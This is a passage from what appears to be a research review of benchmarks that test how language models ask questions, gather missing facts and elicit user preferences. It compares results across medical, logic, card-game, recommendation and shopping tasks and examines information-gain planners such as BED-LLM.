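A model can give the right answer without collecting the facts that support it. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking answers roughly 60% to 70% of MediQ's medical cases correctly from the opening information alone. When Huang and colleagues repeated each question four times, the model was right at least twice in 61% to 74% of cases, depending on the set, so most of the correct answers were not one-off lucky guesses.

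This leaves little room for good questions to affect the score. In one of the three sets, the model got 60% right from the opening information and 88% right with the full information. If it scored 74% after a dialogue, its questions would have produced half of the possible improvement, although 74% looks solid on its own. Another model would have a different starting point, so two models with the same final score could have gained very different amounts from their questions.

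MT-InfoSeek addresses this with task families, which are sets of games with the same opening facts but different targets. The smallest families are the paired logic games described earlier, where guessing from the opening facts gets exactly half the games right. Each gene-regulation problem produces about three games on average, and each clinical problem about four. Each maths problem produces only one, but its answer is a number, which is harder to guess.

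A family makes the benefit of guessing predictable but doesn't remove it, so readers still need to consider the logic scores alongside final sufficiency. The table shows the logic games with three missing facts. The second column is the share of all games in which the model collected enough information, and the third is the share of those games in which it then kept asking.

| Model | Collected enough | Then kept asking | Right answer | Average turns |
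|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 85% | 97.3% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 92% | 93.5% | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 56.0% | 84% | 71.0% | 4.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 40.5% | 67% | 67.5% | 2.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 38.0% | 76% | 69.8% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 27.5% | 85% | 61.8% | 3.7 |

Gemini-3-Flash gave the right answer in 67.5% of the games but had enough facts in only 40.5%. If it was right whenever it had enough facts, it was also right in about 45% of the other games, close to the rate of a coin toss. GPT-5 leads Gemini-3-Flash by about 30 percentage points in final accuracy and by 55 points in final sufficiency.

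### Stopping too soon and asking too long

The same table shows that a model can both stop too early and ask too much. Gemini-3-Flash usually stopped before it had enough information, but when it did have enough, it kept asking two times out of three. This is not visible in the overall rate of excess questions, which across all games was 27.0% for Gemini-3-Flash and 81.5% for GPT-5. The gap is mainly because Gemini-3-Flash less often reached the point where further questions would count as excess.

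Asking too many questions is the less serious fault here, because an extra question doesn't lower the model's score and it can be hard to check that a set of rules leaves only one possible answer. But Huang and colleagues treat every question as an equally small burden, whereas a person may lose patience and a medical test may be expensive or painful.

The team rejected any answer given before the model had asked three questions, to test whether models stopped early only because nobody objected. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking then collected enough facts in 53.2% of games, up from 27.5%, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking in 65.7%, up from 56.0%. GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20B, which had seldom collected too few facts, hardly changed. Each rejection is a signal that the model has too few facts, so the gain doesn't show that the model could have judged this for itself. Even then, the 30B model failed to collect enough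 facts in nearly half of its games, so it was also choosing the wrong questions.

A model's tendency to stop early depends heavily on the task. When Gemini-3-Flash had to predict the final state of a gene network with four missing facts, it averaged only 1.2 questions and collected enough information in 10.6% of games. In the clinical task, also with four missing findings, it averaged about five questions and had the highest accuracy of the seven models tested. Gemini-3.1-Pro collected enough information in 90.6% of the gene-network games, compared with 62.8% for GPT-5, but GPT-5 was far ahead in the logic games. A single benchmark therefore can't show whether a model generally stops early.

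In all of these tasks, the model knows it is expected to ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports a test closer to ordinary work, in which models carried out office tasks with incomplete instructions and could ask the user questions. Across 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through their actions, respectively. By then, a wrong assumption could already have affected much of the work. These rates don't show how often a question would have improved the result, since a model can sometimes find the missing detail in the files.

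### Recovering from a poor first question

A wasted first question usually does little harm if the model keeps asking. For logic games with two or three missing facts, Huang and colleagues compared those in which the first question named a needed fact with those in which the first missed and the second succeeded. Final sufficiency differed by less than five percentage points for 12 of 14 models and by less than ten for the other two. The gene-regulation results were similar but less clear, partly because fewer games had this pattern.

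The comparison somewhat favours the second group, which includes only games in which the model had recovered by its second question. The first group also includes games in which a bad second question followed a good first one. The comparison therefore shows that a missed question does little lasting damage, but not how often models recover.

Continuing to ask questions seems to matter more when more facts are missing. When one fact was missing, models that asked better questions in the first three turns tended to collect enough information more often, with a correlation of 0.60 across models. When three facts were missing, that correlation disappeared, while the correlation between the number of turns and ending with enough information rose from 0.19 to 0.66. Some of the correlation with the number of turns is automatic, because a model that stops after two questions will seldom have three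 facts.

### When the order of questions matters

In the clinical task, one finding can determine which question is relevant next. If a patient's arm pain is worst in the hand, the next question is whether the fingers change colour in the cold, but if it is worst in the forearm, the next question is about redness. A doctor who asks about finger colour before finding out where the pain is worst may waste a question.

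The model is less accurate when it asks questions in the wrong order, even if it eventually asks about everything. The table covers cases with three missing findings in which the model was not given the clinical guidelines but asked about all three findings. Numbers of cases are in brackets.

| Model | Correct after the right order | Correct after a wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.0% (61) | 61.7% (60) |
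| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 69.6% (23) | 50.0% (40) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 63.6% (22) | 40.0% (45) |
| gpt-oss-20B, high effort | 39.1% (23) | 26.0% (50) |

The drop is 13 to 24 percentage points for every model, so it is unlikely to be chance. The three findings contain the same information in any order, so their order can't have made a case harder to solve. The more likely cause is that the models don't know the guideline, as the earlier results for GPT-5-mini suggested.

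The results when the team supplied the guidelines support this explanation. Among cases in which the model asked about all three findings, the share with a wrong order fell from 50% to 6% for GPT-5-mini and from 67% to 8% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Given the pathway, the models nearly always followed it. A better test of order itself would be to give a model the same findings in different sequences and compare its conclusions.

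Huang and colleagues also score order from 0 to 1, based on the number of edits needed to turn the model's sequence into the correct one. Swapping two neighbouring questions counts as one edit, so a model that asks the right three questions but reverses the first two scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. In their regressions, this score was generally the second-best predictor of accuracy, after the share of needed findings that the model had asked about. The published formula also counts each omitted question as an edit, so the order score should never exceed that share. Many of the reported scores do exceed it, so the team must have calculated them differently, and the two predictors are hard to compare without knowing how.

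### Deciding under uncertainty in Eleusis

In a logic problem, a program can prove that the answers leave only one possible target. Many real investigations never reach that point, because several explanations always fit the evidence. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) tests 12 models and settings in this situation using Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s.

A secret rule determines which cards the player may add to a line, for example that colours must alternate. On each turn the model plays one of the 12 cards in its hand and learns whether the rule allows it. The model also writes down its current theory and its confidence in it from 0 to 10, and it may formally guess the rule. A round lasts up to 30 turns. Each model played 78 rounds, three for each of 26 rules, and the score for a round is

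score = (31 − turns taken) − 2 × wrong guesses

A model that finds the rule on turn 10 after one wrong guess scores 21 − 2 = 19 points, the same as a model that finds it on turn 12 with no wrong guesses.

The formula implies a threshold for guessing. If the model's theory has probability p of being right, guessing now instead of on the next turn saves one point with probability p and loses two with probability 1 − p. Guessing now improves the expected score if p is more than 2(1 − p), that is, if p is above two thirds. The true threshold is probably a little lower, because the model also learns from a wrong guess that its theory is false.

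Louapre measures the balance between haste and delay with a boldness index:

boldness = 2 × wrong guesses − turns spent waiting with the right theory

GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, made only 0.28 wrong guesses per round but waited an average of 3.5 turns after it had found the right rule, so its index is about −2.9. It solved 95% of rounds, more than any other model, yet its average score of about 15 was below those of Claude Opus 4.5 (17.0), Kimi K2 (16.2) and GLM 4.7 (15.5). Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 guessed too soon and lost many points to wrong guesses.

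An index near zero isn't necessarily good, because a model that loses five points to haste and five to delay gets the same zero as a model that loses one to each. Delay is also easier to see after the game than during it, because a model that has just thought of the right rule doesn't know that it is right. Some of the turns GPT-5.2 spent waiting were probably useful checks that prevented wrong guesses.

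To separate finding the rule from deciding when to guess, Louapre rescored the games as if every theory counted as a guess without penalty. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose to 20.5. GPT-5.2 gained a little over 4 points, which would take it to about 19. GPT-5.2's caution therefore substantially lowered its score but doesn't explain the whole gap between the two models.

All the models were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, their theory was often right only about 20% of the time. At that success rate, a guess loses an average of 1.4 points. Most models partly made up for this by guessing only at a confidence of 8 or more. Gemini 3 Flash, at its low setting, guessed only a third of the time even at a confidence of 9.

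Louapre's way of counting turns probably exaggerates the overconfidence. A correct theory often ends the round within a turn or two, while a model can hold a wrong theory for many turns, each of which counts as a separate error. If a model is 80% confident in one correct theory for one turn and in one wrong theory for nine turns, its success rate at that confidence is 10%, although half of its theories were right. Counting each theory once would give a fairer figure. The benchmark also has no human scores, so it's unclear whether people would time their guesses better.

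### What another question is worth

Each question in Eleusis carries a fixed one-point penalty, but its benefit usually shrinks as a game goes on. In AR-Bench, as described earlier, progress slowed from 7.7 percentage points in rounds 5 to 10 to 2.5 in rounds 20 to 25, or from about 1.5 points per round to 0.5. If each question carried a penalty equivalent to one percentage point of progress, asking would have been worthwhile only in the earlier period.

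Zhou and colleagues ran much longer games, of 100 rounds, with Llama-3.1-70B. The extra rounds helped a little in the number game but did little to improve the final answers in the detective cases and situation puzzles.

A questioner can't use these averages to decide when to stop in a particular game. Progress can slow because no useful questions are left, because the model can't think of them, or because it hasn't understood the answers it already has. More rounds help little in the last case, as happened in GPT-4o's failed number game.

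## Finding out what a user prefers

In most of the games described so far, the hidden target is one fixed thing, and the questioner wins by naming it. A user's preference is harder to identify. It is usually a matter of degree. For example, someone who likes slow films may still enjoy a fast one with a good story. A preference also has several parts, and sometimes no option satisfies them all. The user may not have formed it before the conversation starts, or may revise it after seeing what is available. The questioner also has to use what it learns to find a film or a hotel that suits the user.

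### A film viewer with hidden weights

The film task in Multi-Turn Puzzles turns taste into arithmetic. As described earlier, the viewers simulated by Badola and colleagues score a film by adding up its weighted attributes, with hidden weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1:

score = w₁ × attribute₁ + w₂ × attribute₂ + …

The questioner sees the attributes of 20 films, and each of its ten questions must ask whether the viewer would prefer one of them to another. It then recommends one of 40 new films, so it can't repeat a film the viewer has already favoured. If the rank-based score runs evenly from 100% for the favourite to 0% for the least liked, the fifth-best film scores about 90% and a random pick averages 50%.

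Suppose films have only two attributes, depth and pace, with weights w₁ and w₂. Each weight can take 11 values, so there are 121 possible pairs. The questioner asks the viewer to compare film A, which has 8 points for depth and 3 for pace, with film B, which has 4 and 6. The viewer prefers A if 8w₁ + 3w₂ is more than 4w₁ + 6w₂, which simplifies to 4w₁ > 3w₂.

| Answer to "A over B?" | What it implies | Pairs left | Gain in bits |
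|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4w₁ > 3w₂ | 73 | 0.73 |
| No | 4w₁ < 3w₂ | 45 | 1.43 |
| No preference | 4w₁ = 3w₂ | 3 | 5.33 |

If all pairs are equally likely, the expected gain is 1.10 bits. "No preference" is a rare answer but very informative, because it leaves only the pairs (0, 0), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8). The questioner can't separate the last two with further comparisons and doesn't need to, because doubling all of a viewer's weights doesn't change how they rank films. The 121 pairs contain only 65 different ratios of depth to pace, plus the viewer who cares about neither.

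The full task is much larger, with eight attributes mentioned in the published dialogues and about 214 million possible combinations of weights, or 27.7 bits. Ten questions with three possible answers each can supply at most 15.8 bits, so no questioner can work out all the weights. The questioner only has to learn enough to choose well among 40 films.

The best second question depends on the first answer. After a "yes", the questioner could compare a film with 5 points for each attribute with one that has 3 for depth and 9 for pace. The answer would divide the 73 remaining pairs into 30, 38 and 5, for an expected gain of 1.28 bits. Comparing two films that differ only in depth would gain nothing, because the first answer already implies that the weight on depth is above zero, so every remaining viewer would choose the deeper film. A questioner that doesn't know the weights can't be negative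 would learn a little from that comparison, namely that the viewer doesn't dislike depth.

This helps explain the difference that Badola and colleagues describe between Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its sample dialogue, the weaker model, Flash-Lite, first compared the top two films in the table, then probed one attribute at a time without building on earlier answers. To test whether the viewer cared about the soundtrack, it compared two films that both scored highly for it, and still concluded that the viewer didn't much like a prominent soundtrack. It reached its conclusion after nine questions and didn't use the comparison it asked for in the tenth.

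Gemini 2.5 Pro first asked the viewer to choose between two films that were alike except that one was deeper and the other faster. Its second question repeated that contrast but made the faster film more emotionally intense, and its third tested emotional intensity more directly. Each comparison made the viewer give up one quality for another, which reveals how much each quality matters relative to the others. As described earlier, the model also revised its conclusions when an answer didn't fit, while Flash-Lite drew eight conclusions from a single comparison. These are simplified samples from two models of different generations, so they illustrate the faults but don't show how common they are. The hand-over experiment with the same task suggests that better questions and better conclusions both contribute to the score.

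### One to three unstated preferences

Tsaknakis and colleagues describe preferences in sentences instead of weights. Each simulated user makes a request that leaves one to three preferences unstated. The questioner has ten turns to satisfy all the preferences and attempts an answer after every turn, as in the team's version of Twenty Questions.

The reported success rates in the following table are averaged across the four models tested and range from 32% to 98%.

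| Topic | One preference | Two preferences | Three preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Personal finance | 83% | 76% | 81% |
| Pet ownership | 86% | 76% | 69% |
| Shopping | 62% | 42% | 32% |
| Restaurants when travelling | 83% | 44% | 39% |

The topic matters at least as much as the number of preferences. All four models did better with three medical preferences than with one shopping preference. Each topic has only ten users, though, so some of the gap may come from those users' particular preferences.

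A model can also succeed without discovering all the user's preferences. Mistral-7B satisfied all three medical preferences in 93% of conversations, with an average stopping turn of 2.3 when failures count as ten. Its successful conversations must then have averaged about 1.75 questions, fewer than the number of preferences. Either users revealed several preferences in one reply, or the answers met preferences the model hadn't learned. The second explanation is plausible for medical care, where cautious general advice suits many people. Scoring an answer before the first question would show how much of the success comes from asking.

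Some models narrow the conversation too early. In the Mumbai case described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B didn't ask about dietary restrictions until turn five. GPT-4o-mini and Claude-3.5-Haiku asked on turn three, after two general questions, and Mistral-7B asked on turn four, after questions about specific dishes and regional cooking. The answer to a question about dietary restrictions can rule out half the list, whereas a question about favourite local dishes can only refine what the user has already mentioned.

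### Learning a preference and then not using it

Tsaknakis and colleagues sort the failures into four types, two in the conversation and two in the final answer. For the user who avoids spicy food, they might look like this:

- **Elicitation error:** the model never asks a question that would reveal the preference.
- **Reinforcement error:** the model learns about it, then asks which fiery curries the user would like to try.
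- **Omission error:** the recommendations ignore it.
- **Dilution error:** the model recommends one mild restaurant and four hot ones.

The most frequent types of failure were reinforcement and dilution, so the models often learned the preference but failed to keep to it. The study tested small models released in 2023 and 2024, but several later studies of other models found similar failures.

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests larger models on travel planning. Its simulated users state their preferences indirectly. For example, a user who wants a direct flight says that they keep a packed schedule and like to minimise time in transit. If the model makes no progress for several turns, the user volunteers a preference. The benchmark counts volunteered preferences separately from those the model drew out by asking.

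In the July 2025 results, no model uncovered more than about 31% of the preferences through its own questions. When models could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most preferences, 26%, but scored 0.307 out of 1 for its recommendations. GPT-4o uncovered 24% and scored 0.329. The gap is small, but the model that uncovers the most preferences doesn't necessarily make the best recommendations.

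Allowing several recommendations for each part of the trip raised GPT-4o's score to 0.710, although it then uncovered only 13% of the preferences through questions. The score counts only the best recommendation, so a model can do well by covering many possibilities. When limited to one recommendation for each part, seven of the 11 models picked an acceptable option 21% of the time or less. Random picks would do roughly as well, because about a fifth of the options on each list are acceptable.

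Longer conversations didn't reliably help, and the extra turns were often repetitive or irrelevant. The number of preferences per choice mattered more. When Qian and colleagues held the total number of preferences constant, models did better with preferences spread over several bookings than concentrated in a few. One hotel that must meet four conditions is harder to choose than two bookings with two conditions each, because missing any one condition makes the whole choice wrong.

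*Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, May 2026) gives stronger evidence that the difficulty comes after the question. It separated the decision to ask from the final answer. Fine-tuning quickly taught models when to ask for missing information, but their final answers remained much less accurate than their decisions about asking, even when those decisions were right.

Stronger models show a related gap. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models requests from users who had misunderstood their own situation, in four fields including personal preferences. In one condition, the model just answered the request. In the other, it was told to first infer what the user believed and what kind of person they were, then use this in its answer. The second condition raised answer quality by an average of 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of the gain may come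 from the instruction itself, which hints that the user's view of the problem matters. Either way, the models had an ability they didn't fully use without prompting.

### Users who reply and users who comment

Tsaknakis and colleagues compared passive users, who only answer questions, with active users, who can comment on drafts instead. Each user had three preferences. GPT-4o-mini's improvement on patent summaries, mentioned earlier, is one result from this comparison.

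| Texts | Model | Success, passive user | Success, active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Claude-3.5-Haiku | 78% | 98% |
| News | GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 100% |
| Wikipedia | Claude-3.5-Haiku | 67% | 80% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 98% |
| Patents | Claude-3.5-Haiku | 80% | 96% |
| Patents | GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 100% |

A draft gives the user something to correct, so the user can reveal a preference even if the model never asks about it. However, conversations with the active user were not consistently shorter. The average stopping turn was later in three of the six comparisons and the same in one, even though failures count as ten turns.

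Tsaknakis and colleagues regard the passive user as more realistic, because people seldom stay so engaged. Conversations between people suggest a mixture of passive and active behaviour. In *τ-Rec-Books*, Narasimhan and Narasimhan (2026) analysed ReDial, a collection of 11,348 dialogues in which people recommend films to each other. People stated 36% of their first requirements about genre, era or origin without prompting, 52% in answer to a question, and 12% only after a suggestion. A recommender would therefore miss most of these requirements at the start if it never asked questions, and would still miss some if it asked questions but made no suggestions.

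### Newer models often don't ask

*τ-Rec-Books*, published in November 2026, tests how much the timing matters when a user reveals requirements. The questioner has to recommend one book from a catalogue of 20,000. Narasimhan and Narasimhan keep each request the same and vary only what the user discloses. In one version, the user states every requirement at the start. In another, the user states one requirement and gives the rest when asked. In the hardest version, the user never states at least one requirement, but accepts or rejects books the questioner proposes.

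The table shows results for requests that some book in the catalogue could satisfy, when the questioner could filter the catalogue by fields such as genre and year. The last two rows show results for simple programs.

| Questioner | All stated | Given when asked | Some never stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 97% | 36% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 100% | 94% | 33% |
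| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 42% | 16% |
| Program that proposes popular books | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Program that also learns from rejections | 100% | 100% | 96% |

GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in all 101 games where it obtained every requirement, so it had no trouble with the search. But it often failed to ask, and in 40% to 49% of the games where the user would have answered, it uncovered none of the unstated requirements.

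The standard instructions already told the models to talk to the user to understand their preferences. With an added warning that the user might have unstated requirements and an instruction to ask before recommending, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rose by 59 points on a subset of the tasks, and every model reached at least 93%. So the models could do the task but didn't take the initiative to ask. The benchmark is an easy test of asking, because one broad question that names every field can reveal everything the user is willing to say.

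The hardest version requires the kind of deduction used in the guessing games. In one example, the user wants science fiction for young adults, published no later than 2001, but won't mention the young-adult part. When DeepSeek asked about genre, the user declined to say more, which implies that there is another genre requirement. After 93 searches, DeepSeek proposed *I, Robot*, and the user rejected it. That book met the stated requirements, so the missing genre had to be one that the catalogue doesn't list for *I, Robot*. DeepSeek then recommended *Fahrenheit 451* without proposing it first, and failed because the catalogue doesn't class it as young adult.

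The better of the two programs lists the possible hidden requirements and crosses out those that a rejected book satisfies. It solved 43 of the 45 tasks. In 78% of their failures, the models recommended a book they had never proposed to the user. Telling the models to propose a book before recommending it, and explaining what a refusal or rejection means, raised their success on a subset of the tasks to between 71% and 83%. The program solved all the tasks in that subset.

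All these requirements are strict conditions on catalogue fields. The benchmark provides little evidence of whether a model could find a book someone would love, which is closer to what the film task is meant to measure.

### Preferences that form during the conversation

Someone buying their first hiking boots can't answer a question about lug depth, because they don't know what lugs are. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that most benchmarks wrongly assume users can answer any question about what they want. They divide product features into three kinds: those users can state a preference about straight away, such as price; those they can judge only after seeing examples, such as neckline; and those they can judge only after an explanation, such as fabric.

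The team tested this with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater and answered questions about ten features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. People differed in which features they found easy or hard. The study is small, and someone who states a preference after an explanation may not still hold it when wearing the sweater.

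The accompanying benchmark, CoShop, simulates such users for clothes, films and books. The questioner has up to five turns, then recommends five items, and the user picks one using only the preferences formed so far. The questioner succeeds if the user picks the target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. The June 2026 results follow.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
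| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start, so poor search ability doesn't explain its low scores here. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when users could answer any question and 27.7% when they needed examples or explanations to answer questions about some features. None of the models explained technical features unprompted, even though their instructions summarised the theory about kinds of feature.

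Some of their questions also had little value. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked the user to confirm a preference they had already stated clearly. When one user wanted a popular ensemble film with a strong female lead, the model spent several turns asking how strict each of these preferences was instead of showing films. It also ended 37% of conversations after two turns, although it was allowed five.

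The low scores exaggerate the problem, because only one item counts as correct in catalogues of 26,000 to 39,000. Recommending a sweater that the customer would have liked just as much counts as a failure. The team also sorted the features by purchase statistics, which produced some odd results. For example, an author's name counts as something that needs an explanation for all 100 simulated readers, so a model that asks for a favourite author learns nothing.

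### Preferences that change when options appear

*ACCORD*, an August 2026 benchmark for shopping and travel, mixes four kinds of preference in each task. Some are firm, but the user doesn't state them until asked. Some are flexible, so an option that misses them still earns partial credit. Some are impossible to satisfy, such as a colour that is out of stock, and the user reveals a second choice only after the model reports the problem. Others are triggered by something the model mentions. For example, a shopper who has never thought about carbon-fibre plates wants them after the model mentions a running shoe that has them.

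The table shows the average score for each kind of preference, counting only the tasks that a model completed. A score of 1 means that the model always satisfied preferences of that kind.

| Model and task | Firm | Flexible | Impossible at first | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1, shopping | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
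| GPT-5.1, travel | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The flexible preferences look easiest mainly because of the partial credit. In the travel task, a missed flexible preference still earns between 0.3 and 0.7. If missed ones earn 0.5 on average, Claude's score of 0.93 means it met about 86% of the flexible preferences, close to its score of 0.88 for firm ones.

Triggered preferences in the shopping task are clearly the hardest, but there are only about 35 of them in 100 tasks, so Claude's lead over GPT-5.1 amounts to roughly two preferences. In the travel task, the score depends on the booking, and the ideal option satisfies every triggered preference, so a model that books it for other reasons still gets the credit. The higher travel scores therefore don't show that models were better at prompting new wishes there.

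GPT-5.1, which played the simulated user, also made mistakes. When it should have revealed a triggered preference, it did so only 78% of the time in shopping and 75% in travel. These lapses lower the scores, but they are too few to explain a score near 0.2.

The best model satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of tasks. The travel results are better than this suggests, because each trip involves about 11 preferences. A model that met each one 81% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 11 in only 10% of trips, whereas Claude met every preference in 21%.

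*ACCORD* also tested a prompt that made models state before each step whether they were unsure what the user wanted and, if so, ask. The prompt didn't consistently improve results. Claude's average number of messages to the travel user rose from 4.5 to 7.5, but its overall score rose only from 0.810 to 0.816. This seems to conflict with *τ-Rec-Books*, where telling models to ask nearly solved the middle version of the task. The results probably differ because one broad question revealed everything in the book task, whereas in *ACCORD* the user doesn't volunteer several preferences at once, and no direct question can bring out a preference that the user hasn't formed.

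### What simulated users leave out

The viewer in the film task calculates every answer exactly. In the two-attribute example, a viewer with weights of 0.3 for depth and 0.5 for pace scores film A at 3.9 and film B at 4.2, and always chooses B. A person with similar taste might hardly notice the difference and choose A. A questioner that ruled out every pair of weights inconsistent with that answer would eliminate the true pair. Real viewers may also contradict themselves or tire of comparisons, so a method that works on exact answers could fail with them.

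Language models that play users differ from people in other ways. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent serving them, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to give complete details at the start and were more polite. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

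Of the conversations that failed the automatic check, people also considered 71% successful. Of those that passed, they considered a third unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check compares the final state of a database with the expected one, so it can reject a solution that satisfies the customer. A benchmark that scores recommendations against a fixed list of preferences could similarly reject a recommendation that the user would like.

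Simulated users can also make a task harder. In *τ-Rec-Books*, replacing the rule-based user with a language model lowered DeepSeek's success by 7 to 10 points, mostly because the simulated users often failed to state every requirement when asked. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulations made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer shifted success rates by up to 9 points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

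These comparisons cover customer service, and in the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, participants played customers with goals assigned by the researchers. The comparisons show how people talk to an assistant, but not how people discover what they like. The sweater study comes closer because its participants gave their own preferences, but it ended before anyone received a recommendation. A fuller test would let people talk to several models about something they actually want, then ask these people whether the choice was right after they had used it.

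## Ways to make models ask and update better

Researchers can find out which step a model does badly by handing that step to a program and measuring how much the results improve. They can do this with an external planner, a program that maintains the belief and chooses among the questions the model proposes. They can also compare two copies of a model trained on different examples, because the copies can end up with different weaknesses.

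### Letting a program choose the question

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built a planner on Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing the experiment that will teach the most. Each turn has five steps:

1. The model proposes a varied batch of candidates that fit the answers so far.
2. The model checks each candidate against every earlier question, and the program discards any candidate that makes a received answer too unlikely. The survivors all get the same probability.
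3. The model sees the surviving candidates and proposes questions that would split them roughly in half.
4. For every pair of question and candidate, the model estimates the chance of each answer. From these estimates the program calculates each question's expected information gain.
5. The program asks the best question and adds the answer to the record.

If only one candidate remains, the program names it. Filbry and colleagues based the open-list method in their own tests on this design, but weighted the candidates by score.

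The model only has to judge what the answer to a given question would be for a given animal, which is much easier than judging how likely each animal is overall. Choudhury and colleagues tested the reverse arrangement, in which the model imagines an answer and then judges which candidates would remain. GPT-4o's success rate on animals was 70% with that version and 93% with the standard one.

The table shows GPT-4o's success rates in Twenty Questions, with 100 targets per topic. The model never saw the list of targets.

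| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Prompting with written reasoning | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Most even split of the candidates | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Entropy rule | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of how current models perform, but the differences between the methods are still informative. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model tested, rose from 8% to 63% on animals, above GPT-4o with plain prompting.

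### What separates the two rules

The entropy rule picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. BED-LLM instead picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the target were known.

Suppose an eagle, a penguin, a trout and a frog are equally likely. "Is it a bird?" has a 50% chance of a yes, so the answer is uncertain by 1 bit. Knowing the animal removes that uncertainty, so the gain is 1 bit. "Is it beautiful?" may also have a 50% chance of a yes, in which case the entropy rule rates the two questions equally. But if the answerer is equally likely to say yes or no for each animal, knowing the animal doesn't help to predict the answer, and the gain is zero.

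Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the same point with a celebrity game. Asking whether the person is European scores 0.80, which is the uncertainty of the answer (0.97) minus the uncertainty that remains (0.17). Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores only 0.01 (0.89 minus 0.88). Nobody knows what most celebrities think about this, so the answer would be hard to predict but would teach the questioner almost nothing.

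BED-LLM did better than the entropy rule in all 18 combinations of six models and three topics, though its five-point lead with GPT-4o on animals could be chance with 100 games. The lead was larger on celebrities, probably because questions about people have unclear answers more often than questions such as whether an animal has feathers.

The second term matters even more for preferences. In a film task, the questioner had five multiple-choice questions to learn the taste of a simulated user, whose profile was a paragraph of text, and then recommended ten films. The entropy rule did no better than plain prompting, while BED-LLM did modestly better. The difference arises because the entropy rule favours questions whose answers vary a great deal, such as one about favourite ice cream, even when the answers have nothing to do with films.

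### Which part of the planner matters most

Choudhury and colleagues also removed parts of the planner one at a time. Without the check against earlier answers, GPT-4o's success on animals fell from 93% to 25%, below the 45% it achieved with plain prompting. The program was then calculating which questions would best split a list that still included animals the answers had ruled out.

In another version, GPT-4o received the checked candidates and the proposed questions but chose the best question by its own judgement. It won 70% of the animal games, so the remaining 23 points came from calculating the gain explicitly. It won only 50% of the celebrity games, little better than plain prompting.

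So the 2024 models had two separate weaknesses. They kept candidates that contradicted the answers, and they were poor at comparing questions even when they had suitable ones. They were good enough at generating candidates and questions, since every version of the planner relied on them for both.

The planner needs many more calls to the model. In the reimplementation by Filbry and colleagues, the program compares up to 15 questions on up to 15 sampled candidates, so choosing one question can require 225 estimates.

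### Looking more than one question ahead

BED-LLM chooses the question with the largest immediate gain, but that question can leave a group of candidates that the model can't narrow further. Suppose six candidates remain and the model has proposed two questions. The first splits them three and three, but the model can't generate a useful follow-up for one of the groups. The second splits them two and four, and a follow-up can divide either group in half.

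| First question | Gain from first question | Average gain from follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits 3 / 3 | 1.00 bits | 0.46 bits | 1.46 bits |
| Splits 2 / 4 | 0.92 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.92 bits |

A planner that looks one step ahead picks the first question, and a planner that looks two steps ahead picks the second.

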